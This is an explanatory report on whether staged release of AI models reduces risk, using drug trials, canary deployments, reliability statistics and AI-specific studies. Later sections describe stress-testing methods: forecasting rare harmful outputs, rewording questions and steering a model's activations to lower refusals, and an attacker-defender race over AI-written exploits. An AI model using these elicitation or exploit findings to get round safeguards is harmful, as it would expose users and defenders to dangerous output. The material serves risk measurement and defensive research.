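# Does tiered release of AI models reduce risk or only delay the discovery of failures?

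## What is a tiered release, and what is each stage supposed to achieve?

A tiered release makes a new product available in stages, each wider or less restricted than the one before. A drug company tests a medicine on a few dozen people before testing it on thousands, and a software company sends an update to a small share of its machines before the rest. AI developers have released some of their models in a similar way since 2019, for much the same reason. No test before release reproduces everything that happens in real use, so some failures appear only once people have the product, and it is better that they appear while few people have it.

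Each stage of a tiered release has its own group of users, its own limits and a decision at the end to go on, wait, change the product or withdraw it. Writers on AI mostly call the practice staged release. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as release to progressively larger groups, which can reveal malfunctions and vulnerabilities before a model is widely available. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), which asked 76 experts to rate 27 ways of reducing AI risks, defines staged deployment more strictly. Under its definition, the developer starts with few users and few applications, and widens access as monitoring raises confidence in the model's safety. This definition is more useful because it excludes releases that expand on schedule regardless of what the first users report,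 which only slow the launch.

Tiers can also be permanent. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three levels of access, for learning, exploration and frontier work, with public bodies deciding who may use what. This differs from a tiered release because access does not have to widen over time.

### The forms a stage can take

A developer can restrict a stage by admitting fewer users, by admitting only vetted users, or by offering a product with reduced capability or stronger safeguards. Developers often combine these restrictions, but their effects differ. A small random group of users behaves much like the later public. Vetted users are less likely to misuse the product, so they are also less likely to show how other people would misuse it. A weakened product can do less damage, but testing it cannot reveal failures that come from the part the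 developer removed.

Drug trials combine all of these restrictions. The US regulation *§ 312.21 Phases of an investigation* (eCFR) sets phase 1 at roughly 20 to 80 people, phase 2 at no more than several hundred and phase 3 at several hundred to several thousand. Researchers set criteria for who may take part. In phase 1, they study side effects as they increase the dose, and starting with low doses is similar to releasing a model with reduced capability. According to *Step 3*, a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), phase 3 trials are more likely to show rare or long-term side effects because they are larger and last longer. The FDA can also delay or stop a trial by imposing a clinical hold.

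A canary deployment restricts only the number of users. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines the practice as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change to a service, together with its evaluation. Engineers compare the updated portion of the service, called the canary, with the portion still running the old version, called the control. If the canary's error rate differs too much from the control's, they pause the deployment and return users to the previous version (a rollback).

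Developers usually restrict AI models through structured access, which means offering the model through a service they control. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Users can work with the model but never hold a copy. The developer can therefore vet users, offer different levels of access to different types of user, cap requests, watch for violations, block offenders and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. A developer can create a tiered release by relaxing these controls in stages, but could also keep the same terms for years.

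How far there is to relax them can be seen from Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, who arranges forms of access from closed to open:

- fully closed
- gradual or staged release
- hosted access, through an application or website
- access through a programming interface, which lets other software send requests to the model
- downloadable
- fully open

Staged release differs from the other entries in this list because it moves a model between positions, usually from a more closed one to a more open one. Shevlane and Solaiman also classify releases differently. Solaiman counts OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019 in four increasing sizes, as a staged release. Shevlane calls it selective disclosure and not structured access, because users could modify what they downloaded and the small versions were worse at harmless tasks as well as harmful ones.

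Releasing open weights, which are model parameters that anyone can download, is the one step on the gradient that nobody can reverse, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Toh and Jain list what the developer can no longer do with each downloaded copy, which is monitor its use, limit its rate of use, revoke access, update safeguards or shut the model down. If a tiered release ends in open weights, any failure the earlier stages missed stays in circulation.

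### What a stage can gain, and what each gain requires

The first possible benefit is detection, which requires somebody to notice that something went wrong, recognise what the failure is, and tell a person who can act. This can only happen if early users do the things that trigger the failure and the developer looks at the right numbers. In an example from Google, a new version fails on 20% of requests and receives 5% of the traffic. The error rate of the whole service rises by only one percentage point, which is hard to see on a chart of total traffic but obvious when engineers plot each version separately. Performance defects typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs at a quiet hour will probably miss them.

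The experts whom Uuk and colleagues surveyed raised similar doubts about AI. Several saw staged deployment as a way to notice unforeseen risks early and adapt. Others objected that some risks emerge only at larger scale or with more diverse users, and that malicious users can wait for the full release. At least one warned of false assurance if a stage misses something major. These are opinions, not measurements. Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to judge each measure under good conditions, in which the law demands it, developers carry it out well and a capable regulator checks on them, so the objections apply even to a stage that a developer runs properly.

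Detecting a failure lowers risk only if the finding changes the next decision. If a company learns of a failure in the first week and still widens access on the planned date, the early discovery has not made the release safer. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, argues for tying release decisions to concrete, testable safety criteria. A developer that writes down such criteria before a stage begins has less room to explain away a bad result. In drug development, a trial phase can end with the drug going no further. By the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs go on from phase 1 and about 33% from phase 2, though drugs drop out for several reasons, including lack of benefit.

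A stage can also reduce harm by limiting exposure, which is the amount of use in which a failure could occur, whether counted in patients, requests or conversations. Low exposure limits the damage a failure does before anyone understands it, even if detection is slow. This works only if the limit holds. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, but Solaiman reports that the weights leaked 12 days later. It also works only if harm grows with use. If a single failure would be a disaster, limiting use only makes that failure less likely during the stage. Without detection, limited exposure mostly postpones harm, because an undiscovered failure will still be there when the product reaches everyone.

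The remaining benefit is a head start, meaning time in which defenders can use a capability before attackers have it or an equivalent. This benefit does not depend on finding a fault in the product. It matters most for AI models that are good at finding security flaws in software, because that skill can be used both to repair flaws and to exploit them. The best-known attempt is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners early access to such a model in 2026.

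*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a race between attackers and defenders. An attacker has to find a software flaw and write code that exploits it. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Because the defender has more steps, giving both sides the same better model speeds both up but leaves the attacker ahead.

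Their model runs in one-week rounds. Each side attempts one step per round with a certain chance of success, so the average wait for a step, in weeks, is one divided by that chance. If both sides have Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the estimated rates imply a working exploit after about seven weeks on average and a shipped patch after about ten, with full installation taking another nine. If the attacker has only the previous model in the comparison, Claude Opus 4.6, the exploit takes nearly twelve weeks on average, so the patch comes first. In the full game, early access for defenders lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.26. Withholding the model from everyone keeps both sides at the older level and loses this benefit, which comes from the difference between the two sides and not from how capable the model is. The chances of success came from a panel of simulated experts, all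 run on a language model, so the figures are more useful for explaining the mechanism than for predicting the outcome of any actual release.

According to Landolt and colleagues, the traditional practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public works if attackers do not already know the flaw, the maker can patch it before others rediscover it, and attackers need long enough to work back from the patch to an exploit. Similarly, early access to a model helps defenders only if attackers lack an equivalent model and defenders use the time. For this reason, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of open-weight release, recommends tying the length of a defender-first release to milestones such as tested patches and protected assets; a fixed period could end before the patches are written.

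### Counting the harm

The damage a failure does before the developer stops it follows from a simple product:

harm before withdrawal = uses per day × failure rate × harm per failure × days until the failure is recognised and withdrawn

A stage lowers the number of uses per day, but it may also increase the number of days before the developer recognises a problem, because fewer users produce fewer failures to learn from. Which effect is larger depends on the case. Suppose, for illustration, that a failure occurs once in 100,000 uses, each user makes 10 uses a day, the developer recognises the problem after ten failures, and withdrawal takes two more days. On average, the two kinds of release then compare as follows.

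| | Stage with 10,000 users | Immediate release to 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per day | 100,000 | 1 billion |
| Failures per day | 1 | 10,000 |
| Time until recognition | 10 days | under 2 minutes |
| Failures before recognition | 10 | 10 |
| Failures during withdrawal | 2 | 20,000 |
| Total failures | about 12 | about 20,000 |

The stage delays discovery by ten days but prevents more than 99.9% of the failures. A tiered release can therefore both delay discovery and reduce risk.

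Stages are most useful for products that are slow or impossible to withdraw. Ten failures occur before recognition whether the release is immediate or starts with a small stage. The whole difference arises in the two days between recognition and withdrawal, when the large release continues to fail 10,000 times a day. If the developer could withdraw the product everywhere in two minutes, the immediate release would cause about 24 failures and the small stage about ten, so the case for a stage would be much weaker. If withdrawal were impossible, as with open weights, the failures would have no upper limit.

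The example also assumes that recognition depends on the number of failures. Google assumes instead that detection and rollback take about the same time with a canary as without one. Harm is then proportional to the traffic exposed, so a canary with 5% of the traffic causes a twentieth of the errors that a full release would. This fits a side effect that takes six months to develop, however many patients there are. The example's assumption fits a failure that becomes visible only after enough similar complaints have accumulated. Many real failures probably lie between the two.

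All of this assumes that the early users run into the failure. If the first 10,000 never trigger it, perhaps because they all write in English and the fault lies in another language, the developer releases the product to everyone and the 20,000 failures still happen, only later. Ending the stage too early has nearly the same result. In the example, one week yields about seven failures, too few for the developer to recognise the problem.

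### A test for the evidence

One can judge a stage by whether anyone found the failure during it, whether anyone acted on the finding, and whether less harm was done than with immediate release. When a stage gives defenders a head start, the failure is a flaw in their own systems, and acting on it means installing a patch.

A stage can pass the first two parts of the test and fail the last, for instance when the developer could have withdrawn a full release just as easily. The last part is also the hardest to answer, because the immediate release never happened. One has to estimate its effects from how many people would have used the product, how often it would have failed them, and how long the developer would have needed to notice the failures and withdraw the product.

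## How rare a failure can a small deployment reveal?

A stage can reveal a failure only if the failure happens while the stage lasts, and a small stage may simply be lucky. The odds are easy to work out. Suppose that each use of a product fails with probability p, independently of every other use. One use goes well with probability 1 − p, and n uses in a row go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is

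1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs on average once in 10,000 uses, the chance of it appearing at least once is about 10% after 1,000 uses, 63% after 10,000 and 95% after 30,000. A stage of 10,000 uses would produce one such failure on average, but more than a third of stages that size would produce none.

### The rule of three

Developers usually have a stage that finished without a failure and want to know how high the failure rate could still be. The usual answer is the failure rate p at which n uses would have had only a 5% chance of producing no failures. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

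If n uses produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 30,000 uses without a failure, the rate could still be as high as one in 10,000. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* points out that the same reasoning works at any confidence level, so a developer who wants 99% confidence can use a bound of 4.6/n.

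Drug-safety specialists routinely use the rule. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance prescribes it even for side effects first discovered after approval, which can give odd results. If a reaction never appeared in trials of 3,000 people, the rule gives an upper limit of one in 1,000 for its frequency, although the true figure may be one in a million.

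The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. If users report only one failure in ten, a developer needs 300,000 uses, rather than 30,000, for a 95% chance of hearing about a one-in-10,000 failure. One report may not convince anyone, either. Even with perfect reporting, a developer needs about 63,000 uses for a 95% chance of at least three such failures, and about 157,000 for the same chance of at least ten.

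### Failures that also happen without the product

The failures discussed so far have been unmistakable. But many bad events also happen without the new product, at what this report calls the background rate, so a single case proves very little. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, planned to follow 1,250 patients. If none had developed liver problems, the rule of three would have put the risk below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases in such a group even without the drug, so they added a comparison group of similar size. The trials of the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield had the same problem.

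With a background rate, the developer has to compare two groups and decide whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Suppose the old version of a service fails on 0.10% of requests and the new version on 0.12%. The number of requests needed in each group is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 0.0010 and 0.0012. z₁ depends on how often the developer will tolerate a false alarm. A two-sided 5% test, for which z₁ = 1.96, raises a false alarm in 5% of comparisons where the versions do not differ, counting apparent improvements as well as apparent harm. z₂ depends on the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference of this size. A power of 80% gives z₂ = 0.84. The square bracket measures how much the error counts vary by chance. The result is 7.85 × 0.002198 / 0.00000004, or about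 431,000 requests in each group.

The number is so large because the test must distinguish a real difference in errors from chance. In 431,000 requests, the old version produces about 431 errors and the new one about 517. Chance alone typically shifts the gap between two such counts by about 31. The real gap of 86 is 2.8 times that, just enough for the test to detect it four times in five.

Without a background rate, a failure on 0.02% of requests would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in only 15,000 requests. A background rate adds more to the required sample as failures get rarer, because halving the difference between the two rates roughly quadruples the number of requests needed to detect it. If a new version adds one error per 10,000 requests to a background of one per 1,000, the comparison takes about 1.65 million requests in each group. A canary deployment needs fewer requests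 on the new version because its control group is large. With 5% of the traffic in the canary and the rest in the control, the canary needs about 245,000 requests to tell 0.12% from 0.10%. Even an unlimited control group would reduce that only to about 235,000.

Small stages are therefore reasonably good at revealing rare failures that are distinctive, but they often miss slight increases in common ones. A chatbot that already gives some wrong answers could give noticeably more of them across millions of users, even if its first few thousand conversations looked normal.

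### What a clean record can prove

A bound such as 3/n leaves out what the developer knew before the stage began. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses Bayesian statistics to include this knowledge, a method that revises a prior belief about the failure rate as evidence arrives. Its main example is the requirement that critical systems in airliners suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The requirement is less extreme than it sounds, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

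Suppose an observer starts with no opinion at all about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours of operation without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini show that the probability of getting through another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for some period without failure has a one-half chance of running for the same length of time again without failure. For even odds of a billion more hours without failure, an observer would first have to watch the system run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous running.

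This formula gives tiered releases poor odds of staying free of a failure, because each stage is usually much larger than the one before. If a model gets through 100,000 conversations without a particular failure, and the next stage has a million, the chance that the next stage is also free of it is 100,000 / 1,100,000, or about 9%. For a 95% chance, the next stage would have to be about a nineteenth of the size of the first. A developer may still be right to go ahead, because one failure in a million conversations is tolerable if the failure is a bad recipe, though not if it is a workable plan for a biological weapon.

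Stronger prior beliefs give better odds, but someone has to justify them. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants to conclude after only 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours must essentially have believed it before testing. A good track record helps less than one might hope. If an observer starts with no opinion of a development method and it succeeds n times out of n, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 86% after five good releases in a row.

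Developers also change their products between stages, usually to fix faults found in the last one. These repairs bring diminishing returns because developers find the frequent faults first, leaving the rare ones. In test data from a command and control system, total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except another long run without failures.

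Littlewood and Strigini never meant to set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a follow-up to their original article, they note that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests practical. The doubts are then about other things, such as whether the software that marks each output as correct or faulty is reliable.

### How far past safety supports the next stage

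*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that the standard ways of expressing ignorance can be dangerously optimistic when a system has shown few or no failures, because they add unjustified assumptions. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by using only one or two beliefs that the assessor can defend and assuming the worst about everything else.

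Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, applied this approach to the gradual rollout of self-driving vehicles. The assessor supplies a single number, P, the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault at all. The system then runs for some time without a mishap, and the assessor wants to know the chance of getting through a further period k times as long. If there is a fault, let x be the chance that the system would have survived the past period anyway. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of a clean future period is

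[P + (1 − P) × xᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P) × x]

The conservative answer is the lowest value this expression takes for any x. With P = 0.9 and k = 5, the answer is 0.94. The worst case is a fault with x of about 0.69. Such a fault would probably have stayed hidden so far, but it has an 84% chance of causing a mishap in the longer period ahead.

Bishop and colleagues define the confidence horizon as the length of future operation that the evidence supports at a chosen level of confidence. The table shows how high an assessor's prior probability of no fault must be for different horizons.

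| Next period, as a multiple of past use | For 90% confidence of no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

When the next step is small, a failure-free record adds much to an assessor's confidence. An assessor who gives even odds that the system has no faults can be 95% confident that it will run without failure for a further period one fifth as long as the record so far. For a hundredfold step, the small stage adds almost nothing, because the assessor must be about as confident beforehand as he or she wants to be afterwards.

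Growth also shortens the horizon in calendar time. With a constant fleet and k = 5, one clean year supports five more. If the fleet grows linearly from zero, the factor falls from k to √(k + 1) − 1, and one clean year supports about a year and a half. If total use doubles every month, as it might for a popular AI product, the horizon is about 2.6 months, however long the clean record becomes.

Slower expansion shortens the horizon less. In one of the paper's examples, five test vehicles run for two years and production then starts at ten vehicles a month, which cuts the horizon to 10 months. If production instead starts at three a month and rises to ten after a year, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months.

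These results depend on strong assumptions. Mishaps must be independent and equally likely on each use, and neither the system nor the way people use it may change. A single mishap invalidates the argument. There must also be a substantial chance that the system has no dangerous fault, which Bishop and colleagues find plausible for simple vehicles in a mine or factory but not for self-driving cars on public roads. An assessor can instead start with confidence that the failure rate is below some small bound, but the predicted rate can then never fall below that bound. If the bound were one in 1,000, the assessor would still predict one in 1,000 after a billion uses without a mishap.

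Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than average US drivers takes 275 million miles without a fatality, according to the classical calculation that Bishop and colleagues cite. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars cause only one death per 10 billion miles would still need 69 million fatality-free miles.

A small doubt about a system's safety can account for nearly all of its estimated risk. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) describes an assessor who is 90% sure that the chance of a mishap per mission is one in 10 million, but thinks it might otherwise be one in 100. The overall risk is then about one in 1,000 per mission, almost entirely because of the 10% doubt.

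It also matters whether the tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) considers an assessor who is unsure of this. As the system passes more tests, the assessor's conservative confidence in it rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. One possible explanation is that a very long run of successes also suggests that the tests keep repeating one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that confidence does not fall if the assessor sees a real chance that the system has no faults, as with a simple safety system for a nuclear reactor. Few people would see a real chance that a large language model has no faults.

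### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

All the methods above treat each use as a success or a failure, so a stage with no failures yields only a count of successes. Language models can provide more information because they usually pick their words partly at random. The same request can get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on another, so a developer can measure how likely each request was to cause a failure, even if it didn't.

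*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this to forecast failures at a larger scale than the test. Its procedure, the Gumbel-tail method, has four steps.

1. For each of m test queries, estimate the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities, so that one in a million and one in 100 do not both look like zero.
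3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share S of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach the higher scores.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n would exceed, where n is the number of queries expected after release, and convert this score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, with location μ and scale β. The share of queries above a high score ψ is then close to exp(−(ψ − μ)/β), so its logarithm is close to a straight line in ψ with slope a = −1/β and intercept b = μ/β.

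To find the score Q that one query in n exceeds, set S = 1/n. The line then gives −ln n = aQ + b, and so

Q = −(ln n + b) / a

With the Gumbel values of a and b, this becomes Q = μ + β ln n, which rises with n as it should. Jones and colleagues print ln n − b instead of ln n + b, which seems to be a slip because it contradicts both the preceding line of their derivation and their appendix. The forecast probability is exp(−exp(−Q)).

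Suppose, for illustration, that the fit to 1,000 test queries gives a = −3 and b = −11. The fitted line then gives an elicitation probability of about 2% for the worst query in the test. It predicts about 16% for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 43% for the worst of 100,000. So even if the model almost always refused the worst query in the test, the fit would predict that somebody will later find wording that works nearly half the time.

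Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. To save computation, in most experiments they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, not of harmful answers in general. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they made forecasts for the worst query, across a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten, but some missed by so much that the average error was a factor of about 50.

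Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they give a developer false comfort. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the risk from the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ones. A more realistic experiment sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for key information. In cases where no test query elicited this information more than half the time but some later query did, the Gumbel-tail method predicted that outcome 75% of the time.

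A forecast that may be off by a factor of ten can still support a decision if it is far above or below what the developer would accept. However, the experiments only tested increases in scale of up to 1,000-fold, and popular models now answer billions of queries a day. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation is another attempt to predict failures before release.

The method needs good estimates of very small elicitation probabilities, which take a lot of compute to get by repeated sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a way that takes less. They first showed that checking one answer per question can miss many failures. They asked five small models with safety training 313 harmful questions, without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but when they sampled 10,000 answers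 per question, at least one was harmful for 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

They use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it refuses less often, collect answers from this unsafe version, and then weight each answer to correct for the alteration. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each occurrence of that answer counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000, whereas plain sampling needs about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing such an answer even once.

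Angell and colleagues also found that small changes of wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. They had another model rewrite the questions without trying to get round the safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in 8 million, but for one rewrite it was 28%. Users could ask the original question thousands of times during a release stage without revealing how often the rewrite produces a harmful answer.

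Angell and colleagues then used the estimates from 30% of the rewritten questions to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This test was easier than the one Jones and colleagues used, because the two sets were similar in size and a random split put rewrites of the same question in both. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a second model to judge which answers are harmful. Angell and colleagues have so far tried it only on single questions to models that do not reason before answering.

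### When later use differs from earlier use

Every calculation in this section assumes that later use resembles earlier use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the same software can be much less reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one setting to another. Bishop and colleagues give the example of vehicles tested in summer, whose record is a poor guide to how they will perform in winter. Jones and colleagues draw test and deployment queries from the same source, and their simulated attackers, unlike real ones, do not learn from failed attempts.

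Evidence from one setting can raise confidence in safety in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a self-driving vehicle that moves to new driving conditions, which the assessor has good reason to think are no more dangerous than the old ones. With 200 clean trials in the new conditions and none in the old, the assessor's confidence that the vehicle meets the safety target is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean trials from the old conditions raises it to about 89.9%, and further trials there would barely increase it.

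Unrepresentative early users can lower the chance of revealing a failure by much more than a longer stage raises it. Suppose a model fails once in every 200 uses in a certain language, and that this language accounts for 2% of the public's use. The public then sees one such failure in every 10,000 uses, and a representative stage of 30,000 uses has a 95% chance of revealing it. If the language accounts for only 0.05% of use during the stage, early users see one failure in every 400,000 uses. The same 30,000 uses then have about a 7% chance of revealing it, and the developer would need 1.2 million uses for a 95% chance.

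## What does phased access to drugs and vaccines show?

Medicine has the longest record of releasing products in stages. Companies must record what happens in each trial, and regulators keep collecting reports after a drug goes on sale, so researchers can check what the early stages missed.

Researchers test for different things in each phase of a drug's trials. According to *FDA Expanded Access Program*, a 2017 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), they use phase 1 to identify the drug's most frequent side effects and measure how the body processes it, usually in healthy volunteers. In phase 2, they test whether the drug works in people with the disease, and in phase 3, they test it in more kinds of patients and at more doses. Of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1, about ten reach the market.

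A trial's size and length limit which side effects it can detect. By the rule of three, if 80 people take a drug in phase 1 and none has a certain reaction, the reaction could still affect as many as one user in 27. Phase 3 trials are larger, but The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reports that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. A side effect that takes a year to develop will not appear in such a trial, however many patients it has.

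### A first stage without pauses

On 13 March 2006, a contract research company in London first gave people TGN1412, a new antibody that stimulates the immune system's T cells. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) is an account by the hospital doctors who treated the volunteers. Eight healthy men received infusions ten minutes apart, six of the drug and two of a placebo. Five of the six men on the drug developed severe headaches after 50 to 90 minutes. Their blood pressure fell after about four hours, and within 16 hours all six were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. All six survived, although two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

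The small first stage did limit the harm. The company had planned to enrol 32 men in groups of eight, and the UK regulator suspended the trial the next day, before the second group. A pause after the first man's dose could have limited the harm further. All six men had received the drug within little more than an hour, at about the time the first symptoms began. If the researchers had waited two hours after the first dose, they would have seen the man's headache and shivering, and if they had waited a day, they would have seen him in intensive care and the other five would have escaped. The pause would have worked only if the first man received the drug rather than a placebo, and the trial's plan gave a placebo to one of the first four men at random.

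The danger was partly foreseen. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) quotes a letter on the drug company's notepaper in which an immunologist called the risk of such an immune reaction low but not impossible. Neither the regulator's medical assessor nor the ethics committee questioned the short interval between volunteers. The monitoring was also too slow to help. Suntharalingam and colleagues report that a private laboratory elsewhere analysed blood taken eight hours after the infusions, so the results were not available while the men were deteriorating.

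The regulator's first inquiry blamed the drug rather than the trial's design. In the BMJ's *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design*, Joe Collier, a professor of medicines policy, objected that dosing the men one at a time could have meant fewer serious reactions, and the trial's timings support him.

An expert group set up by the UK government later took the same view. It recommended giving the first dose of such drugs to one person and leaving enough time for reactions to develop, according to *experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*, a report from CORDIS, the European Union's research news service. The Royal Statistical Society wanted researchers to justify the interval between volunteers in every first trial in humans and to state how long safety results would take to arrive. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued a guideline on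 such trials in 2007. It revised the guideline after a volunteer died in a trial in Rennes in 2016, according to *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*. EMA's *Revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials* (2017) covers criteria for stopping a study, continuous review of safety data and rules for moving to the next dose.

Waiting a day after dosing the first volunteer barely delays a trial and greatly reduces the harm from reactions that are severe, common and quick. It doesn't reduce the harm from rare or slow reactions, which is why so many safety problems are discovered only after approval.

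### What comes to light after approval

In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, with follow-up ending in February 2017. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) and FDA safety communications. At least one of these events affected 71 of the drugs, or 32%. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, and for a quarter of the affected drugs it was six years or more. The 71 drugs had 123 events in total: 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals.

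Events were 2.2 times as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant for serious diseases on the basis of an indirect measure of benefit. They were 1.9 times as frequent among drugs approved close to the FDA's deadline for a decision, which fits earlier work on review deadlines by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues. But drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest, so a quick review is not in itself a bad sign, perhaps because the FDA can decide quickly when the evidence is clear. Events affected 60% of psychiatric drugs and 21.4% of drugs against cancer and blood diseases, according to Fricker's report on the study for the cancer news service ecancer.

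The figures for accelerated approval look much worse in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026), a later study of 52 cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020. The FDA took some safety action after approval on 36 of them (69%), and the median time to the first action was 2.2 years.

Most of the gap between 32% and 69% arises because the two studies counted different events. Mooghali and colleagues counted new entries in the "warnings and precautions" part of the label, and 33 of the 52 drugs had one. Downing and colleagues did not count these entries. Only six drugs had a new boxed warning, four had a safety communication and two left the market for safety reasons, so at most 12 drugs, or 23% of the sample, would have had an event by the older definition. That is close to the 21.4% for cancer and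 blood drugs in the earlier study, although there had been less time for safety problems to emerge with the newer drugs.

Not every event counted in these figures is a failure of the trials. A new warning may mean that doctors can now use a drug more safely, and the FDA often judges that the drug is still worth having. It later granted accelerated approval for further uses of nine of the 36 drugs it had acted on. Three of the 222 drugs were withdrawn, which suggests that trials keep out most drugs whose harms outweigh their benefits, unless regulators are too reluctant to withdraw a drug once doctors rely on it.

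A higher rate of later safety actions can be a sign of better surveillance. In the study of cancer drugs, the FDA had required safety analyses in the follow-up studies of 13 drugs. It later took safety action on 12 of them, compared with 24 of the other 39. Mooghali and colleagues suggest that active surveillance helps to find harm. The FDA may also have required the analyses because it already had doubts about those drugs. A drug with no later warning may be safe, or nobody may have looked closely for harm.

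The time to the first event is harder to defend. Approval usually removes the limit on exposure all at once, so a problem that takes four years to recognise causes four years of harm at full use. Surveillance found these problems only after use had spread beyond a small group of patients. Neither study counted the patients harmed before the problems were recognised, so we can't tell how much harm a more gradual launch would have prevented.

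### RotaShield

The vaccine RotaShield shows how trials can fail to establish a rare harm even when a few cases appear in them. It protected infants against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea. A few vaccinated infants in the trials developed intussusception, in which part of the intestine folds into itself. This can block the bowel and kill a child who is not treated promptly. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* (Yen, Healy and colleagues, 2016) reports that the trials were not designed to measure this risk, and that the difference in rates between vaccinated and unvaccinated infants was not statistically significant.

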